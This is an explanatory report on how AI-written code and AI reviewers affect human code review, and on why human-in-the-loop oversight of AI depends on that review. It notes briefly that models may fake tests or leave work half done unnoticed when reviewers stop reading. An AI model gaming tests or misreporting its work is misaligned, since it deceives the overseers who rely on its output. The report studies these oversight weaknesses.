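# How AI assistance changes group review and the human oversight that depends on it

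## What does group review do, and why does AI oversight depend on it?

In group review, one or more people other than the author examine a piece of work before anyone accepts it. Checking a partner's tax return before it is sent is a small-scale example. Programmers review each other's code, scientists review each other's papers, editors review reporters' articles, and auditors review companies' accounts. In each case, people who haven't examined the work themselves, such as users, readers or investors, rely on the review.

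Language models now write much of the work that goes through group review. They also serve as AI reviewers, which are language models or agents that comment on, score or approve work under review. A teacher who has a chatbot grade essays is using one. Many plans for keeping AI safe put a human in the loop, which means that a person must check or approve an AI system's output or action, much as a bank may phone a customer before it releases an unusual payment. Such a plan is a form of group review in which the author is a machine, and it has the weaknesses of group review as well as any that AI adds.

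### Four routes to approval

Suppose a programmer wants to change how a shop's app calculates postage. Because the app's code is shared, she opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change that others review before it is merged into the shared code. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues), a survey of 327 studies from 2013 to 2025, describes the usual steps. The developer submits the change, and one or more reviewers, usually colleagues, comment on it. She revises it and replies to the comments, a reviewer approves it, and she merges it. The reviewers see the changed lines next to the old ones, her description of the change, and often the results of automatic tests. Approval means that a reviewer thinks the change is fit to join the shared code. It doesn't guarantee that the code works, and a reviewer can approve a change without running it.

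When a manuscript about a new blood test reaches a journal, an editor decides whether it merits review and, if so, typically sends it to two or three scientists in the field. They see the text, the figures and any supplements, but seldom the laboratory notebooks. The editor weighs their reports and decides whether to publish. Publication means that a few specialists found the methods sound enough and the result worth printing, but nobody has repeated the experiment. In machine learning, conferences do much of the reviewing that journals do in other fields, and on a far larger scale. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them without knowing the authors' names, while 708 "area chairs" ran the discussions and recommended decisions (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become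 More Arbitrary*).

When a reporter files a story about a suspicious council contract, an editor asks whether it holds up and who the sources are. A copy editor then checks names, figures and wording. A lawyer also reads it if somebody might sue. Some magazines employ fact-checkers who call the sources again. These reviewers see the draft and any of the reporter's notes they ask for, but they mostly take the reporter's word for what was said in interviews. By publishing the article, the outlet vouches for it with its reputation and money.

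A company's annual accounts get the most formal review. Junior staff of an outside audit firm compare samples of transactions with invoices and bank records, and a manager reviews their working papers. The partner in charge reviews the major judgements and signs the opinion. For listed companies, a second partner who took no part in the audit commonly looks it over before the first partner signs. Auditors can demand far more evidence than a journal's reviewers can, but they still work from samples. By signing, the partner gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error big enough to sway the people who rely on them, but does not guarantee that the audit would have caught every fraud.

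Approval in all these trades covers less than outsiders tend to think. It also happens in layers, so an audit partner mostly reads what the juniors wrote about the invoices and has to trust that the juniors looked at them.

### What review does besides finding faults

Formal code review began as a way to find errors. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described how IBM ran it. About four people took part: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. They studied the material alone and then met. One of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the group looked only for errors and left solutions for later. Sessions stopped at two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

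Fagan reported that inspections of a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna caught 82 percent of the errors found by six months into use. That is a very good result, but Fagan was an advocate of the method, and the figure excludes errors that had not yet surfaced. In one systems-programming case, the share was about two thirds.

Even these inspections also taught programmers which kinds of mistakes they tended to make. Programmers learned this within days and usually made fewer of those mistakes later in the same project. Fagan insisted that managers never use the results to appraise programmers, presumably because people who expect to be punished for their errors have little reason to help find them.

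Code review today is lighter than it used to be, and its by-products have grown relative to finding defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by content, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44 percent of the programmers, but only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Another 29 percent were about making code tidier or more readable.

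All but one of the interviewees also brought up learning as a benefit of review, although the interviewers had no question about it. Reviewers learn how a part of the system works, authors learn better ways to write it, and several managers said review trains junior developers. Managers also valued the fact that nobody could change the code in secret. One wanted review to groom "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. In practice, shared ownership means that somebody else can still repair the code when the expert leaves. People in other trades learn through review too. A junior auditor learns the job largely from the working papers that a manager sends back, and a young reporter learns what counts as proof from an editor's questions.

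The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence on defects because it comes mostly from what developers say. Only 12 of the 570 Microsoft comments passed on knowledge explicitly. When Caulo, Scanniello and colleagues set out to measure the training effect across 32,062 pull requests, they knew of no earlier study that had tested it against project records.

Review also determines who is responsible for a mistake. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a way to distribute and reinforce responsibility within a team. If a bad change gets through, at least two people were involved. The consequences for reviewers vary widely. An audit partner who signs off carelessly can face a regulator or a court, while the anonymous reviewer of a flawed paper usually faces no consequences and its authors take all the blame.

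### How well review worked before AI

Reviewed code tends to have fewer defects. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed changes were twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. The software researcher Doğan recounts a study of three open-source projects in which changes with little participation in their review were more likely to show defects after release. These are correlations, and teams that review carefully may well be careful in other ways too.

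Even so, much of the review was thin. Two of the terms for describing such review refer to what a project's records show. A substantive review contains at least one comment written by a human, while a silent approval is a human approval without any comment. A third term, rubber-stamping, refers to what the reviewer did, which was to approve work as a formality without the examination that the approval supposedly certifies. A silent approval may still follow a careful examination, just as a parent may read every line of a school form before signing it without comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) warns that maintainers may likewise inspect a pull request and leave no trace.

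*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) investigated how often a review without comments is a negligent one. ("LGTM" is programmers' shorthand for "looks good to me".) In five large software projects, 64.7 percent of the pull requests had reviews without comments. When the researchers examined reviews by hand, superficial ones were 3.5 times more frequent among those without comments than among those with them. Pull requests without comments also had more late commits, which are changes the author added after the reviewer had approved. But the issues behind them were not reopened significantly more often. The lack of comments was therefore a sign of weaker reviewing, but without clear damage on that measure, and some changes are surely too small to need comment.

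In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS tested scientific peer review by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that of the 166 papers that completed the review process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

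Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0 percent. Two committees that each accepted a fraction p of papers at random would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them, which is 35.1 percent at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7 percent. Review by thousands of experts thus removed roughly a third of the disagreement that random acceptance would have produced. Some of the remaining disagreement was harmless, because many papers were borderline, and counting near-ties as agreement lowers the figure to 16.0 percent. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same noise from ordinary reviews at another conference, ICLR, and gets about the 2021 figure when it simulates committees of three.

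Where does the noise come from? Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

Here f is the quality that all of a paper's reviewers see in it, b is how harsh or generous a reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's private opinion of that particular paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Once the chairs had corrected for harshness, shared judgments of quality accounted for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or almost exactly half, of the variance in scores, and private opinion accounted for the rest. Accepted papers' scores were unrelated to their citations over the next seven years. Among rejected papers, those with better scores were later cited more, so the two chairs concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at picking out strong ones.

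Some of this disagreement is useful. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree closely and still be wrong. That would be a common-cause error, one that several reviewers make together because they share a source, such as the same AI summary. Reviewers who differ can catch each other's mistakes. In 2021 the conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them, presumably because a separate second review had exposed the problem.

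### What a human in the loop has to bring

AI developers already rely on human approval in their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. Anthropic classed 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026 as work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that the model does most of a task and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, said that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Some laws now require human oversight of risky systems.

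Besides relying on human review, developers run automatic tests and monitors, and they can restrict what a model they distrust is able to do. But a person who reads the output may notice that a model has faked a test or left the work half done, and this becomes less likely if people stop reading. Bodkin and colleagues object that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and that nothing in the definition of "leads" requires the human to understand what the model did.

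Anyone who relies on such an approval is assuming five things about the person who gave it.

Group review requires someone to actually look at the work, and a recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review at Anthropic as the step that now delays the others, which gives everyone a reason to rush it.

The person also has to look carefully, and a known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion, or to miss what the system did not flag, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, drivers follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign, and writers overlook a misspelt name because the spellchecker did not underline it.

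The reviewer must also feel accountable for the outcome. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less duty to act when others could act instead. For example, a lift can stay broken for a week because every tenant assumes that another has reported it. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that people who saw themselves as accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias.

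A second opinion is useful only if the reviewer forms it independently. Anchoring makes that harder, because a judgement that people see first pulls their own towards it, as when someone values a house after hearing the asking price. Seeing an AI's verdict before reviewing the work has the same effect, and if several reviewers see the same verdict, they are more likely to make a common-cause error, where they are all wrong for the same reason.

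Last, the reviewer has to know enough about the work under review. Of the programmers whom Bacchelli and Bird surveyed, 91 percent said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and many said that people who knew the code gave deeper comments and were more likely to find subtle defects. Much of that advantage is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. When a machine takes over that practice, people can lose the skill or never acquire it, which is called deskilling. For example, someone who has always driven by satnav may be unable to cross their own city without one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because the overseers' own abilities decline.

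## Do people still review code when AI writes most of it?

At the company with the most detailed published records, people still review most of the code. But they review a smaller share than before, and comment on less of what they review, because output grew faster than the number of people available to check it. Researchers found no sudden drop in the code's quality, though their measures would miss a slower decline. In open-source projects, whether people still review most of the code depends heavily on what counts as a review.

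### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (PRs) each merged per month within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 PRs at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90 percent of PRs carried the company's label for AI-authored work, and the average active developer opened 44.3 PRs a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

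To estimate how much of that rise came from AI, a study by He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which combines comparisons between AI users and non-users with comparisons between each developer and their own past. Comparing users with non-users alone would be misleading because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. Comparing developers only with their own past would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

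Suppose Ana starts using AI in March and goes from 20 PRs a month to 26, a 30 percent rise. Over the same months, colleagues whose use of AI did not change go from 20 to 22, a 10 percent rise. The estimated effect of AI is Ana's growth relative to theirs, which is 1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18, or 18 percent. "Staggered" means that people started in different months, so the researchers lined up each developer's record on that person's own starting date. The method assumes that without AI, Ana's output would have grown at the same rate as her colleagues'. Before developers started using AI, their output was not rising relative to their colleagues', which supports this assumption. That doesn't rule out the possibility that Ana also decided to work harder in the month she started using AI.

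The main estimate was that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two stricter versions of the method, which compared AI users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. The rest of the doubling affected all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell whether AI caused it. Reviewers had to deal with all the PRs regardless of the cause.

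### The arithmetic of reviewer load

The company's total volume of PRs grew 3.1-fold, while the number of developers who acted as reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Output per developer rose 2.1-fold, which means the number of people writing PRs must also have grown about 1.5-fold. Hiring more engineers would not easily have fixed the review load, because each one would add a reviewer but also about twice as many PRs as an engineer used to write.

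The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of PRs reviewed by AI rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. Substantive reviews, defined as those with a human-written comment, fell from about 39 percent of PRs to about 21 percent, while silent approvals stayed at around half.

The number of PRs tripled, so percentages alone don't show how the amount of reviewing changed. If the starting shares describe early 2025, then for every 100 PRs at that time there were 310 by April 2026, and they divide roughly as follows.

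| What people did with the PR | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of PRs that people commented on rose by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Figures from He and colleagues also show that the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Most of the extra PRs therefore got a silent approval or no human review at all, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

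PRs that got a substantive review also waited longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least about 63 hours from first draft to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall waiting times recovered only because fewer PRs went through the slow queue. Late in the period, the company began to approve some PRs automatically.

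The staggered comparison supports the finding that AI raised output, but not the finding that AI reduced human review. Everyone got AI reviewers at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare with, and the evidence on review is a before-and-after record of one company. The rising volume of code is the obvious explanation for the decline in human review, but managers may also have decided that AI reviewers made some of it unnecessary.

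### Did the code get worse?

The share of PRs that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. That share would be expected to rise if thinner review had let more bad code through. Reverts per developer did rise by 1.4 times, but PRs of all kinds rose by 1.8 times on the same estimate.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their own AI-labelled work. In the week after merging such a PR, authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (where a project's code is stored). They were also more likely to open a new feature there, and the two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. These authors were busier in general, with no sign that they spent a larger share of their effort on repairs.

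Reviewers did not approve AI-written work more readily than other work. He and colleagues compared pull requests (PRs) by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. The AI-labelled PRs received about 9 percent more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review. They also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging, although they needed no more rounds of revision. Human review declined across all PRs, regardless of who or what wrote them. A larger count by Zhong and colleagues also suggests that reviewers were not more lenient with AI-generated code. Across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

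These results are encouraging, but a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change. Counting reverts therefore misses undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. The check on repairs covered only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within two weeks, so it missed any repair by a colleague. The company may also have tended to apply its AI label to safer changes.

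Bug-fix PRs per developer grew 2.6 times, while new-feature PRs grew 2.1 times. Without the company's list of reported bugs, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were finally fixing old bugs or fixing new ones in AI-written code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out problems that emerge more slowly. The company was also close to ideal for AI coding, with many new repositories and generous budgets.

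### Why open source gives different numbers

Human review appears much less common in open source. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review. Only other AI agents reviewed 23 percent, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16 percent.

Much of the gap comes from how review is defined. The GitHub count treats every PR without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it, whereas He and colleagues count silent approvals as human review. If they had required a comment, their figure for the end of the period would have been 21 percent instead of 68, not far from the GitHub count's 16. The GitHub count also includes unmerged PRs, so a maintainer who closes an unwanted PR without reading it adds to the unreviewed total even though no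 unreviewed code was merged.

In projects that had PRs from both humans and agents, people visibly took part in the agents' PRs almost as often as in the humans' (30.1 versus 30.8 percent). But about 26 percent of human comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on humans' PRs. Someone who writes such an instruction has looked at something, but may be acting more as a co-author than as a reviewer.

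Review also works differently in open-source projects than in companies. An employer can require an approval before anything merges and assign a particular employee to give it. An open-source maintainer is often a volunteer who may ignore changes submitted by strangers, and the owner of a small project may have nobody else to ask for a review.

Maintainers have responded by being more selective about which PRs they spend time on. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that few rejected a PR simply because AI had written it. They would spend time on a small one if a person had explained and tested it and would answer questions and maintain the code later. If the author skips the explaining and testing, the reviewer has to do it. Some projects have turned such expectations into rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by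 Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 percent required human involvement.

The share of PRs merged without human review also depends on when they were counted. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced the histories of 2,860 open-source repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged PRs had received no human review. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 percent, slightly below the 14 percent for PRs by humans. The projects seem to have trusted agents' work too readily at first and then applied their normal rules to it, the opposite of what happened at the company in He and colleagues' study.

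In the average project, the PR's author was the only person to take part in 40.1 percent of the agents' merged PRs, and in practice that author was usually the developer who had set the agent to work. Somebody else took part in 25.4 percent, compared with 48.0 percent of the humans' PRs. If the agent is a tool, the developer who ran it was checking their own work, and independent review was about half as common for agents' PRs as for humans'. If the agent counts as the author, that developer was an independent reviewer, and the share of agents' PRs with independent review rises to 65.5 percent, well above the humans' share. Both readings are defensible, so Agarwal and colleagues decline to say whether oversight got stronger or weaker. The records don't show whether the developer read the code as an independent reviewer would or merely accepted it, which is the important question for safety.

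Individual reviewers also appear to relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs during the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written PRs in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

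This could be habituation, where people stop looking hard because nothing has gone wrong so far. It could equally be a sensible response to better code, which deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, since the agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Their result is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' trend, because more PRs can get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely, and the two datasets overlap by only a few months.

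How AI developers review their own code matters most for AI safety, but Bodkin and colleagues have less direct evidence on this. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, human reviewers left fewer comments per line of code as output grew. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote of the company's research code, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### What reviewers report

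Project records don't show how carefully a reviewer who leaves no comments read the code, so it helps to ask reviewers directly. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had very heavy reviewing duties. They then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code and received 2,590 usable responses. About 9 percent of those invited replied, and people with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply.

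In the survey, 62 percent of respondents said it was difficult to keep up with the volume of review, while 18 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent said keeping up had become harder since authors began using AI, and 22 percent said it had become easier. The survey also asked how often reviewers met particular problems and whether each had become more or less common since AI arrived. A few hundred people answered each question about change.

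| Problem | Met at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The code was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 27% | 40% | 26% |
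| There was too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author's response did not address the comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

The reviewers knew their reviews had become shallower. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others blamed targets that counted merged PRs, or managers who saw how fast AI writes code and forgot that somebody has to read it.

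Code authors described their changes better, presumably because AI writes the descriptions, and were more likely to address reviewers' comments. The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents about careless authors and repeated mistakes, perhaps because the researchers had picked them for their heavy review loads. Listening only to a team's busiest reviewers would overstate the problems in the average reviewer's experience.

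Of those who had reviewed code before AI, 56 percent found it more mentally draining than it used to be and 24 percent did not, while 53 percent reported less patience and focus for it. Their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring to 62 percent, while 19 percent disagreed. The managers in Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study valued review partly because it trained junior developers, which works only if those developers read the comments. When authors paste comments into a chatbot and send back its output, the reviewer teaches no one. One interviewee described the role as "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

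The respondents thought review still had some of its other benefits. Half said it was now less valuable for learning new ways to code, but they were split on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with how the whole system works. 71 percent said their attention had shifted towards higher-level questions, such as a change's design and purpose. This shift can be an improvement if machines now catch the small errors, but it can also happen because people no longer have time to read every line, and the interviewees described both.

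### How practitioners explain the change

Agarwal and colleagues also studied why review was changing. They collected blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, had a language model tag the claims in 3,100 of them, and assembled those claims by hand into a diagram of 26 factors and 67 causal links. The diagram shows what practitioners believe, and some of the sources were companies that sell review tools. The researchers present it as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

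Most accounts begin with load. When there are more PRs but no more reviewers, each PR gets less attention and reviewers catch fewer faults. One engineer described an overloaded reviewer as "skimming, not reading". Overload also tires reviewers, and tired reviewers care less about doing the job well. This part of the map has the best support from other sources. He and colleagues recorded more silent approvals as load grew, and Newman and colleagues' respondents reported hastier reviews and more fatigue.

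Practitioners also say the polish of AI-written code makes careless work harder to spot. Reviewers used to take messy code as a sign that its author had been careless. AI removes that sign without necessarily removing the mistakes. Some reviewers compensate by reading AI-written code more closely and with more suspicion. That may be why AI-labelled PRs drew extra comments at He and colleagues' company, although those PRs may also have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

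Another complaint is that AI-written code comes without a reason. A reviewer can ask a colleague why an odd line is there, but if an AI wrote it and the colleague never thought about it, nobody knows. The reviewer must then work out what the code was meant to do before judging whether it does it. The survey evidence on this is mixed. Reviewers met more authors who couldn't explain their changes, but they were no more likely than before to say that they lacked the author's reasoning when they needed it.

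The most worrying part of the map is a loop in which people who skim code don't learn how it works, so they review the next change less well and are more tempted to skim it. Agarwal and colleagues found many practitioners who believe this, but belief is weak evidence for a process as slow as the loss of skill. The loop can also run the other way, with suspicious reviewers reading closely and getting better at it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that much depends on how a team organises its reviewing, and not on AI alone.

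### What reviewers say would help

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies had helped most, and the favourites moved work from the reviewer back to the author. When respondents picked their top two changes to how a team or company works, 27 percent chose expecting authors to review their own PR before submitting it. The next most common choices were giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26 percent), writing down unwritten knowledge about the code (19 percent), having management encourage review (16 percent) and requiring PRs to be ready before anyone is asked to review them (15 percent). Only 3 percent chose meetings or messages about a team's reviewing culture.

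Respondents ranked three tactics for managing their own attention almost equally: concentrating on the most important parts of a PR, setting aside more time, and reviewing a smaller area of the code. Among ways of using AI in review, they again most liked having authors go first, by running an AI reviewer on their own work before a colleague sees it. All of these rankings are based on what people found helpful, and nobody has yet tested whether these practices catch more faults.

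Some 82 percent of these developers had already tried the most obvious remedy, using AI to help with reviews, most often to understand a PR. Seventy-eight percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 percent said it had made them worse, while 68 percent said it had made them faster.

Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users, probably because developers with too much to review are the most likely to seek help. The result suggests that adopting AI review is not enough to clear the backlog, though it doesn't show that AI review is useless. More than half of reviewers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent said that at least half the time they relied on AI, they worried that they had not looked closely enough themselves. The developers had found ways to make AI reviewers more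 accurate and concise, but they offered no remedy for relying on them too much.

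## Does an AI's review help a human reviewer find more faults?

Most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed believed that AI had improved their reviews. Testing that belief requires code with known faults, so that researchers can count how many a reviewer finds with and without AI comments. In a 2024 experiment of this kind, professional developers found no more of the serious faults when they started from an AI's review. AI reviewers have since become much better at finding bugs on their own, so it is now just as important to know what a person adds to the AI's review.

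### How AI comments steer a reviewer

Suppose a colleague has twenty minutes to review a 200-line change to the shop app's postage code, and an AI reviewer has already commented on lines 30, 85 and 140. The real fault is a rounding error on line 110 that overcharges customers abroad. He starts with the comments because nothing else on the page looks like a problem. Checking whether each one is right means opening other files, which takes most of his time. When he reaches line 110 he is in a hurry, and the absence of a comment suggests that something has already checked it. The author fixes the three flagged lines, and the reviewer approves the change with the rounding error still in it.

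The reviewer made an error of omission when he missed the fault on line 110. If he had made the author change a correct line because the AI objected to it, that would have been an error of commission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes these as the standard forms of automation bias. It also cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, except where checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task unaided. A reviewer can easily check a comment that names an input that crashes the program, but not a comment that the design "may not scale", however well the AI argues for it.

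The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI.

Software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms for decades, so radiologists met these problems long before programmers did. Kunar (2022) notes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that correct marks help people find cancers but incorrect ones make them worse at it. According to Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the software fails. But people don't always treat an unmarked area as clean. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers picked out 29 cancer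 cases that the software had not marked, although taking part in a study may have made them more vigilant.

A mark on a passage can also make reviewers look at it for longer without making them read it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and swapped the labels between participants. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent where the code was complex. Yet their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which was the researchers' measure of thoroughness. The labels concerned who wrote the code, not whether it had faults, and the researchers did not count the faults participants found.

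### An experiment with planted faults

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in twelve small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. They compared 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. A third of the reviews started from scratch. Another third started from a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and the reviewer could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. The rest started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review themselves but told participants that a machine had produced it, to see how people would work with a nearly perfect AI reviewer.

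| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues in the review supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average number of issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept 89 percent of ChatGPT's points on average. Their reviews got longer, but the extra points were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted faults and 1.6 for the other issues ChatGPT raised. ChatGPT missed some glaring faults, including a function that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal but used base 8 instead of base 16. Neither kind of supplied review made developers more confident, and neither saved time, because developers still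 had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted faults on average, so the developers who received them added very few. A person who finds 50 percent and an AI that finds 42 percent would together find about 71 percent if they searched independently (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). The developers may have fallen short of this because they stopped searching once they had a list, or because ChatGPT found the same easy faults they would have found anyway. The bottom row of the table favours the first explanation at least in part, since developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on fewer different parts of the code and mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged.

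Developers in the experiment found just as many planted faults with the AI review as without it, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far in calling the AI review "counterproductive" as a starting point. With 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment couldn't measure small effects, and the uncertainty in its main estimate runs from the AI review halving the odds of finding a planted fault to doubling them. "Serious" is relative here, since most of the planted faults were problems like duplicated code or misleading documentation, and only a minority made the program do the wrong thing.

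Researchers have not settled whether the result holds for current AI reviewers, which do much better than the AI in the 2024 experiment. That AI missed more than half of the planted faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) still cites the experiment as the controlled evidence on how AI reviews affect expert reviewers, and in October 2026 Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue.

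### How good AI reviewers are alone

Yang, He and colleagues built a benchmark from real bugs in 98 popular open-source projects. In each of its 1,000 open-source tasks, an AI agent reviews a pull request that contained a bug, without being told it has one, and ranks its findings. The agent passes if the bug is among its top five findings.

The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 percent of the bugs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7 percent. A review by the best agent took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

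Half of the tasks came from bugs that human reviewers caught before the PR merged, and half from bugs found only afterwards. The human reviewers therefore score 50 percent only because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The best agent caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Counting every bug caught by either the reviewers or the agent gives 50 + (64.2 / 2) = 82.1 percent.

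The 82.1 percent figure is 10.2 percentage points above the 71.9 percent that the agent caught alone, so people can still add something. But it holds only if they still find everything they found before there was an AI review to read. If they only check the agent's list, as the developers in the 2024 experiment mostly did, the pair will catch no more than 71.9 percent.

People were relatively better than the agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Some agents failed because they relied on a misleading comment or pull request description. On two large private codebases at one company, scores fell by up to 25.5 percent. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, so finding them took more knowledge of the rest of the system, which experienced staff are likely to have.

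The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent can pass a task with one correct finding and four useless ones. A person then has to sort through all five.

### What happens in real projects

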